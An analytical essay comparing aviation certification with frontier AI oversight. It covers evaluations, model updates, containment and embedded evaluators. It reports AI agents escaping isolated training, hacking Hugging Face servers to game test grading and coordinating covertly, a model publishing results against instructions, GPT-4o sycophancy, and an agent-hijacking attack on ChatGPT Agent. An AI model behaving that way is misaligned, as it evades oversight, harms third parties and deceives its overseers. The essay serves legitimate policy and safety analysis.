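The obvious candidate for a fixed design in AI is a model's weights, the numbers produced by training. They are stored in a computer file, so an inspector could easily confirm that a developer is using the version it submitted. But a model's abilities also depend on the software around it.

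The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, publishes ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions. Suppose a model scores 60% on them with a plain harness that is the same for every developer's model, and 95% with one its developer designed to manage the information the model works with. If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80%, this model would need them based on the second score but not the first.

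The lower score is appropriate for comparing the model with its competitors, but estimating how dangerous a model could become requires the higher score, or one higher still. METR (2024) gave three reasons for testing a model with enhancements: thieves or employees might modify it, users will try many prompts and tools, and a developer might have adjusted it to fail the particular tests an outsider uses.

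The surrounding software can also make a model safer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that its models' tendency to break into computer infrastructure during one hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. The company designed this measurement itself, after the incident described below, and it covers only one kind of test. Even so, the reduction is large enough that certification should account for the surrounding software.

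A small change to the instructions can have the opposite effect. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok spent about 16 hours posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X. The company blamed an update to code that supplied the chatbot's instructions and said the underlying model was not the cause, so an inspector who had approved the model's weights would have found them unchanged.

A certificate could cover the whole service instead. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends reproducing the tools, filters, guardrails and memory that real users encounter. Testing this way is more realistic, but measurement is harder. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel points out that each step from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation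 in the results.

Aviation's practice of certifying engines separately from aircraft suggests a compromise. An evaluator could test the weights, which correspond to the engine, with the best available tools and no safeguards to find out what a thief could do with them. The evaluator could then test each service, which corresponds to the aircraft, as its users will encounter it. Both tests would be needed, because a service can be safe to use even if its weights would be dangerous if stolen.

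The comparison becomes less helpful when customers connect models to their own databases, browsers and payment systems, as they routinely do. Each connection is roughly equivalent to fitting new equipment to an airliner, but it doesn't require a supplemental certificate. Requiring one for every connection would be unreasonable, so a certificate for the service would have to list the kinds of tools and permissions it covers.

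### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how the two systems would treat an ordinary change. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users excessively, praising poor ideas and endorsing bad decisions, and by the weekend screenshots of its replies had spread widely on social media. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

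OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the effect of another reward that had limited flattery.

Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests and safety checks and gave the new version to a small group of users. The test results looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later admitted this was the wrong decision.

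Part 21 would first have required someone to classify the change. OpenAI expected a fairly subtle update and did not announce it in advance, so its staff might well have called it minor, and a Boeing unit member is allowed to make that kind of judgement. Yet a new training reward can alter the model's answers on any subject, so probably no one could have shown beforehand that the update would have no appreciable effect on "operational characteristics".

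As a major change, the update would have required OpenAI to show compliance with each rule it affected. OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave included a rule against flattering users, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured flattery. In aviation terms, OpenAI had a requirement with no means of compliance. The FAA and a manufacturer agree on the means of compliance before they test the aircraft, so they would probably have noticed the gap if the certification basis had covered flattery.

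The testers' misgivings would also have carried more weight in aircraft certification. Several Part 25 rules concern how an aircraft handles, and a pilot's opinion is accepted evidence for them, so an unfavourable opinion needs an answer even if the instruments show nothing wrong. Aviation has this advantage on paper, at least, but Boeing's test pilot called the MCAS failure "catastrophic" in 2012 and the FAA never heard about it.

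Requiring approval for each update would have delayed releases. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and if each approval had taken six months, most of the updates would have been out of date by the time they were released. Approval might also have slowed the repair. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and started restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. An aviation regulator would not object to restoring an approved version, but Sunday's new instructions would have been another design change needing approval.

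For a fault like this one, a slower release would probably have done more good than a certificate. If OpenAI had set a rule for stopping, given the update to 1% of its users for two weeks and measured how much it flattered them, it would have learned most of what it needed to know. A slower release works here because OpenAI could withdraw the update within a day, before most of the harm had happened. It could not withdraw stolen weights or instructions for making a pathogen.

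### When a change needs a new review

AI laws and proposals also have to distinguish a new product from a small revision. The test is usually whether a model is materially more capable than, or substantially different from, one the developer has already assessed, though the wording varies.

| Regime | Trigger | Who applies it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | A "significant" change: new configuration or construction, or old assumptions no longer valid | The FAA | Current rules apply, with exceptions |
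| California's SB 53 | A new model, or a "substantially modified" one | The developer | The developer publishes a report |
| EU code of practice | The model is not "similarly safe or safer" than an assessed one | The developer, subject to challenge by the European Commission | Normally, evaluation by independent outsiders |
| Anthropic's policy in late 2024 | Four times the effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements | Anthropic | A comprehensive assessment |

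Effective computing power is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic's old test was the most precise of these, and it measured improvement since the last fully assessed model. That baseline matters because small improvements add up. If each of five updates makes a model 10% better at some dangerous task, the last version is about 61% better than the original, although no single update looks important. The FAA's duty to consider earlier changes serves much the same purpose.

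A test based on capability would have missed the GPT-4o update, because the new version was not noticeably better at anything dangerous and its faults lay in how it behaved. The FAA's second criterion, whether the old assumptions still hold, is better suited to AI because it covers changes in both capability and behavior. If a developer's safety argument depends on the model refusing certain requests, then anything that makes refusal less likely should trigger a review, even if the model's test scores stay the same.

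A model can also become more dangerous when its developer has changed nothing. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests retesting after significant changes such as new tools, specialised training or longer context windows, and also after outside developments. For instance, another company may publish better software for running agents, which lets users get more out of an old model. Aircraft have no close equivalent, because other companies' advances don't improve the performance of a plane already in service. The FAA can therefore tie its reviews mostly to the manufacturer's own changes and to reports of trouble in service.

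#### Similarity to an earlier model

The EU code allows a developer to avoid some outside evaluation by showing that a model is similar to one already assessed. This is sensible in some cases. For example, a smaller, cheaper model that does worse than its predecessor on every relevant test doesn't need another full biology assessment. The rule is a problem when a model looks similar to the assessed one but turns out not to be.

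Relying on an earlier design's record is easier to justify in aviation than in AI. When Boeing keeps a part unchanged, decades of repair records still apply to it. Those records are weaker evidence about new parts and how they interact with old ones. MCAS, for example, was a new system that used an existing sensor for a more dangerous purpose. In AI, further training can change any of the weights, so an engineer cannot point to a section of the model that is the same as before. The developer can keep the same filters, but they are now applied to a different model.

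Size is also a poor guide to how a model will behave. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Yet Greenblatt (2026), a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research who helped to investigate, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The comparison is imperfect because he did not give the number of agents running on each model, but it is still evidence against expecting models of similar size to behave alike.

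To show that a new model is similar to an earlier one in the respects that matter, a developer has to test those respects, which is most of the work it hoped to avoid. Similarly, to show that the 737 MAX was like earlier 737s during an MCAS failure, Boeing would have had to test pilots in a realistic failure, and that test would have shown that the aircraft were different.

### Test flights and experimental certificates

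A prototype aircraft can crash before anyone approves its design. The FAA addresses this risk with a separate experimental airworthiness certificate, which allows a manufacturer to fly an unapproved aircraft for research or to show compliance.

The certificate comes with operating limits. The manufacturer must test the aircraft over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. It cannot carry people or cargo for payment, and it normally carries only the crew needed for the test. The aircraft must stay within an assigned area until the manufacturer has shown that it is controllable throughout its normal range of speeds and manoeuvres and has no hazardous characteristics. Because these limits keep most of the danger away from the public, the FAA can issue the certificate without knowing whether the design is safe.

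They do not protect the crew. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed in New Mexico during a take-off test, killing all four people on board but nobody else. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Gulfstream had used take-off speeds that were too low, and that the test team had made increasingly aggressive attempts to achieve them. Gulfstream had not properly investigated unexpected rolls on earlier flights.

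Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that AI developers can offer the same protection. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, he compares the July 2026 incident to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people "who weren't even passengers".

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI traces the incident to training runs in May and June 2026. The company was training several research models as agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Many of these agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. On 12 May one of them left a note for the others in a software store they all used, and within two weeks another had reached the internet through it.

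An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the store in early July did not know about the notes or see their importance. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, rebuilt the store and allowed hacking tests to resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such warnings. Gulfstream's engineers had also had warnings on earlier flights.

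The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them, and some of those may have been impossible. The 198 exercises made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed among themselves. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercises were marked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. They broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

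The agents were trying to get past a check they had read about in a paper on ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so all this effort was pointless even for their own purposes. A few agents refused to take part, and others wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and then joined it.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, after agents had turned back to the company's own systems, and its staff connected the alert to the intrusion the next day.

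OpenAI had run the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It also had monitors that could scan agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors with the incident in mind, and the outside investigators did not check the claim. They spent six days at OpenAI, and their agreement with the company excluded assessing how well its safeguards worked.

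In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each incident was. But the day before OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, it had also disclosed that it had withdrawn another unreleased model from internal use. Transformer reports that this model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and published them.

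### Can a final test come too late?

Apollo Research argues that examining only the finished model is not enough to deal with scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. The training run contains evidence about how the behaviour arose, and the finished model may hide it. OpenAI has since agreed to give Apollo's researchers some intermediate versions of its models and records of their training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

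The Hugging Face incident supports Apollo's conclusion for a simpler reason. The attack happened before there was a final version to approve, so a test of that version could not have prevented it, whether or not the agents were scheming. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model, so a law that required approval only before release would never have applied to it. Salvador's scheme, which requires permission before training, would at least have given a regulator a reason to examine the model.

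Testing earlier versions more often would not fully solve the problem either, because the attack took place during a test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) makes the same point, that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge in pre-release testing. Evaluators cannot simply leave the safeguards on, because they need to know what the model could do without them. Test pilots deliberately stall an aircraft for a similar reason.

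In a separate disclosure, OpenAI described other incidents in which its models had reached the public internet during external tests with reduced safeguards. In one, UK AISI had intentionally left internet access on and switched off the filters that block hacking, to better match the conditions of a real attack. Tests that reveal more about what an attacker could do also need stronger containment.

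Containment rules could serve the same purpose as an experimental certificate. A developer would get permission to train or test an unproven model if it kept the model away from outside systems, monitored it throughout and had someone ready to stop it. OpenAI has adopted much of this voluntarily. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

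OpenAI has also designed its new network controls so that one compromised component can't by itself give a model access to the internet. This is very close to aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. In May and July, one shared software store had let the agents both communicate and reach the internet.

An official could inspect these measures without first settling how to measure a model's intentions. Before a test, the official could check whether the monitors were running, whether the network was isolated and who had authority to stop the run. These checks are much easier than establishing that a model is safe, and they would have exposed at least one serious gap in July.

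The main weakness of the comparison is that a prototype aircraft does not look for a way out of its test area. OpenAI had tested its barrier before the incident, but the agents got through by finding unknown faults. Regulators would therefore have to assume that any one barrier will fail, and developers would have to attack their own barriers repeatedly with models at least as capable as the ones inside. Even then, nobody could calculate the chance of an escape the way engineers calculate the chance of two sensors failing together.

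### Unapproved models at work

Flight-test limits also don't fit how AI companies use new models. Boeing cannot earn money by carrying passengers in a prototype, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model for its own coding and research as soon as the model is useful, which is called internal deployment. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that companies may use their most advanced systems this way for long periods, with wide permissions and out of regulators' sight.

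The possible harms differ from those of a failed test. Transformer describes how an employee could remove a model's safeguards and use it for an attack, or a model could quietly distort the experiments its developer relies on. The second harm is still largely hypothetical, but models already do a large amount of work for developers. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code, though that figure does not separate out code written by models it had not yet released.

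A strict equivalent of the experimental certificate would ban such work until somebody approved the model. Developers would rightly object that they learn a great deal about a model by using it, and that the ban would slow their research more than any release rule. A regulator could instead allow internal use in stages, much as a test aircraft is cleared in steps to fly faster and further from its base. A new model might begin with isolated tasks, then gain access to ordinary company code, and only later to the systems that train or monitor other models. OpenAI's current rules partly do this by requiring monitoring whenever a model of GPT-6 Astra's class uses tools, including in everyday work. However, OpenAI wrote those rules for itself and can relax them without anyone else's approval.

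## Who can check the developer's findings

Anyone who checks a company's safety findings needs enough expertise to recognise a mistake, access to the product and the evidence about it, legal power to act on the result, and enough independence to report something the company won't like. A checker can have some of these without the others, though people often treat them as one thing and call it "outside" review. A Boeing unit member has the expertise, most of the access and some of the FAA's legal power, but works for Boeing. An investigative journalist is independent but may have none of the other three.

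### The FAA and the company's data

The FAA has at least some of the expertise, access, authority and independence needed to check a manufacturer's findings. It employs engineers and test pilots, can require a manufacturer to produce the data behind a claim of compliance, and can refuse the certificate. It makes no money from selling aircraft, although manufacturers, airlines and members of Congress all press it to approve aircraft promptly.

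The FAA's access is weaker in practice than its formal powers suggest, because it learns about a design mostly from documents the manufacturer writes. In a 2021 audit of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. The agency could have demanded those assessments at any time, but its staff had to know what to ask for.

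The FAA also had few people to question Boeing. Its Boeing office had a staff of 47, of whom 25 were engineers and project managers (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). Boeing's ODA had about 1,500 people, or 60 for each of the 25. If each of those 60 made one finding a week, an FAA engineer who spent an hour on each would work 60 hours and have no time left for the findings the FAA keeps for itself.

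The ratio is rough. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that Boeing sent a 2022 survey to only about 1,000 unit members, which would make the ratio 40 to one. But the Inspector General found that engineers in the Boeing office struggled to balance their own certification work with their oversight of Boeing's.

The FAA has since added the Boeing office to its staffing model. FAA (2021) describes a revised version that also records the hours FAA staff spend on oversight tasks, such as training unit members and reviewing certification plans. The agency can now calculate how many more staff it needs, but it still has to hire them.

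The FAA's legal power is much harder to dispute. In 2022 it renewed Boeing's ODA, the authorization that lets the company do some certification work on the FAA's behalf, for three years instead of the usual five. It also asked Boeing for improvements, including better protection from interference for the employees who do this work. An American AI developer needs no such authorization to assess its own models, so no agency can limit how long it may do so.

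### What the 96% counts

Many accounts of the MAX say that by 2018 the FAA was letting Boeing certify 96% of its own work. An online encyclopedia article, *Organization Designation Authorization*, repeats this without defining "work". The New York Times published the figure in 2019 and attributed it to an agency official. The figure could be a share of certification plans, individual findings, documents or hours, and these shares could differ a great deal. Without knowing which it is, nobody can properly compare it with another company's figure or with an earlier year's.

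The 2021 audit gives a better-defined figure. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported that by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the MAX's certification to Boeing. That is 79 of 91 certification plans, each of which covers one part of the aircraft and sets out which rules apply to it and how the manufacturer will show compliance.

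Other figures are roughly as high but measure different things. A 2015 audit found that one manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft, according to a passage quoted in *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing*, by the watchdog group POGO. Aviation Week reports that for several decades, delegation on large aircraft has routinely exceeded 90% of plans and 90% of the documents due under each plan.

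That last claim is hard to reconcile with a draft slide published by the FAA (2023), which shows Boeing's delegation rising from 39% before the ODA programme to 82% after it. According to a footnote, the 39% dates from before an earlier form of delegation to companies, so the two sources may use different starting dates. The slide also shows that the programme's effect varied by company. Delegation fell from 68% to 55% at Cessna but rose from 10% to 91% at HEICO, which makes aircraft parts.

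Even a well-defined percentage gives every plan the same weight. Suppose a regulator keeps only four of a design's 100 plans. If those four cover the flight controls and the other systems most likely to cause a crash, 96% delegation may be safer than 60% delegation by a regulator that spends its time on seats and galleys. The FAA delegated the MAX's plans for the flight controls and the stabiliser, which covered MCAS, and this is a more serious criticism of the agency than any of the percentages.

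No comparable percentage exists for frontier AI in the United States, because delegation means handing over a decision that the government would otherwise make. The developer makes all the findings, and the government was never responsible for making any of them.

### Governments that test AI models

Governments can test frontier models. By May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations.

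In July 2025 CAISI's staff found a problem that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how they found two new security weaknesses. CAISI at first thought that other protections made both useless to an attacker. Its staff then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI had an interest in presenting this as a successful partnership, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product.

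The UK AI Security Institute has built some of the hardest hacking tests. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

The institute also pointed out that no one was defending its simulated network, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Still, government employees designed the exercise, ran it and decided what counted as success. In this respect they depended less on Anthropic than the FAA's engineers depended on Boeing to understand MCAS.

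#### What the testers lack

Money is one limit on government testing. The British institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the body that became CAISI. ITPro reports that some OpenAI researchers each use more than $7,000 worth of AI processing a day. Over 250 working days, six such researchers would use more than $10 million. A government tester therefore has to rely on the developer's generosity to run thousands of copies of a model on long tasks, or else test less.

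The second limit is time and access before release. Outside testers have had anywhere from no access to more than 20 working days. A short test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right tools or prompts. Access to models that a developer keeps for its own use is rarer still, but developers can provide it. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let the non-profit METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

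CAISI also has no authority to forbid a model's release. The executive order of June 2026 provides for government review of frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily. If CAISI found that a model's safeguards were useless, it could only inform the developer and other parts of the government. The British institute is in the same position.

Both bodies would do quite well as testing laboratories but would fail as regulators. They employ people who can find serious faults, and neither sells AI models. But the developer can end their access, and a tester that expects to need the developer's cooperation again has some reason to soften its criticism.

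#### The European Commission

The European Commission has much stronger powers but less experience using them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, and if these don't settle whether the developer complies, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including through its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

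CAISI lacks these powers, but even the Commission does not work like the FAA. A developer can release a model in Europe without the Commission's approval, so the Commission has to notice a problem, collect evidence and act while people are already using the model. The Act also applies mainly to models that a company puts on the market, so a pure research model, like the main one behind the Hugging Face incident, may fall outside it.

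The Commission may also have too few specialists. Its AI Office had roughly 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on other subjects, such as research funding. The Commission has hired outside contractors to help with safety testing. This is sensible, but in the near term it means the Commission depends on other organisations for much of the expertise it needs to use its legal power. A contractor that also wanted work from AI companies would bring back the conflict of interest the Commission is supposed to avoid.

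### METR moves into Anthropic

Outside assessors can get around the shortage of time and access by working within a developer, with some of the access its employees have. Amodei made these embedded evaluators the first step in his September 2026 plan for pacing AI development, and Anthropic announced its most extensive arrangement of this kind so far on 15 October.

Under that arrangement, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

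Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access, the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. In the lowest tier, an evaluator does a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is now in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

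Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic wants evaluators to meet: expertise, including the ability to tell when a test has gone wrong because the model is pretending to be well behaved; financial and operational independence; sufficient access; and freedom to publish. Any regulator would also have to meet the first three, but its fourth would be legal power rather than freedom to publish.

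Anthropic also compares the scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic concedes the parallel isn't perfect. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop what it is doing, but METR can't give a developer such an order. Even bank examiners miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost over $6 billion on trades made by its London office, even though a federal regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank.

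#### The fight over publication

Anthropic did not reach these terms immediately. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already worked with controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted.

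Both companies reasonably worry about leaks. Details of how a company trains its best model could be very valuable to a competitor, and an evaluator may soon be working for that competitor. But the same details can bear on the model's safety. For example, if an evaluator of the 2025 GPT-4o update could not have mentioned the reward based on users' ratings, it could have reported that the model flattered people but hardly explained why.

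In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Part of Anthropic's case rested on a survey about how people used its model, much the same kind of evidence it had used to clear Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its size, the wording of its questions and people's general difficulty judging such matters accurately.

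Five months later Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. But no rule required Anthropic to withdraw its conclusion or produce better evidence. When an FAA engineer decides that a manufacturer has not shown compliance, the manufacturer must still show it unless a manager overrules the engineer.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's plan in September by promising that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

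METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the access it has agreed, and it may later test OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to assess a model's alignment after its main training. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model from its internal calculations. Its work will be mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns.

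Apollo's agreement is the most fully described. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and examine four claims about whether models try to subvert their developer's intentions, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

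A fixed list of claims is a better starting point for Apollo than a general request to check whether a model is safe. Each claim is definite enough for Apollo to reject, and together they are close to the kind of argument a safety case needs. But the list can omit the most important question.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

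Suppose an engineer mentions that the team switched a monitor off for a week because it produced too many false alarms. If Apollo had access to the monitoring records, it could look for the gap and publish the finding without OpenAI's help. If it didn't, its readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip but also gives it considerable control over leads from its own staff.

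#### Altman's promise

Many AI safety researchers think these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

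Mother Jones found further limits. In many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team speaks to. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

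Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident before the company dismissed him, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He has reason to resent OpenAI, but he also knows better than most what such investigators need. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as voluntary work with credible partners, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord that it and other companies signed in September, without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

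OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The reply is partly fair, since four months with Apollo may teach both sides how to do this better. But the lack of standards doesn't explain the gap, because there were none in September, when Altman made the promise, or in October, when Anthropic gave METR broader access. OpenAI could argue that it took on four organisations at once, while Anthropic has so far given this level of access to only one.

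### Unit members and embedded evaluators compared

An embedded evaluator and a Boeing unit member both work inside a company and see documents that the public does not, but in other respects they are nearly opposites.

| | Boeing unit members | METR's team at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Boeing | METR | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR or Transluce |
| Who pays their wages | Boeing | METR | Their own organisations |
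| Access | Boeing's engineering data | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff, with three exclusions | Selected models, records and staff; varies by assessor |
| Whose judgement counts | The unit member's, on the FAA's behalf | Anthropic's | OpenAI's |
| Power to stop a release | Can refuse a finding that the design needs | None | None |
| Right to publish | No general right | Yes, subject to narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Yes, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
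| Protection from retaliation | Federal law since 2020 | No specific law | No specific law |

The payment row simplifies the facts. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, directly for evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also had a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, evaluators argue that nobody in this role should have other significant commercial business with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

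Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. A company that has turned down such an offer may be more independent than most, but OpenAI could make another.

Unit members gained protection from retaliation after the crashes. The 2020 law made it illegal to interfere with their FAA duties, for instance by putting undue pressure on them or giving them conflicting work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The law also required the FAA to appoint advisers for unit members, and by 2022 every member of Boeing's unit had a named contact at the agency. But an expert panel that later reviewed Boeing for the FAA found that unit members still doubted whether the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

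Embedded evaluators don't work for the developer, so it cannot fire them, but it can end their access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but know that "it comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers have signed the open letter asking for protection from retaliation.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how this pressure can work without any threat. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by the findings. But they also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. They deserve credit for disclosing this, since readers could not have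 detected it from the report.

### How far the ODA warning applies

Unit members act with the FAA's authority, so one who is too accommodating can turn a weak analysis into an official finding that other people rely on. An embedded evaluator such as METR cannot do this, because its opinion doesn't make a model legal to release. If METR is too lenient with Anthropic, it may falsely reassure the public, which is a real harm, but it doesn't remove any official requirement. The main risk is that METR publishes an alarming finding and Anthropic releases the model anyway. Giving evaluators more access or independence would not fix that.

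Like the FAA, evaluators can be short of staff. The Hugging Face investigators had six days and more material than they could read, so they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than that of human researchers. One investigator, Greenblatt, complained that the agents' reports often left out key details or were wrong. The FAA delegated findings to Boeing's engineers for a similar reason, but those engineers understood aircraft. An evaluator whose AI agents run on the developer's models would also be relying on the product it is checking.

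Apollo Research acknowledges that a developer knows more about its own training runs than any outsider can. But it argues that a specialist that studies several developers can recognise patterns none of them would see alone, and can spread the cost of its expertise between them. It adds that this works only if such reviews become normal, rather than a single arrangement with one cooperative company.

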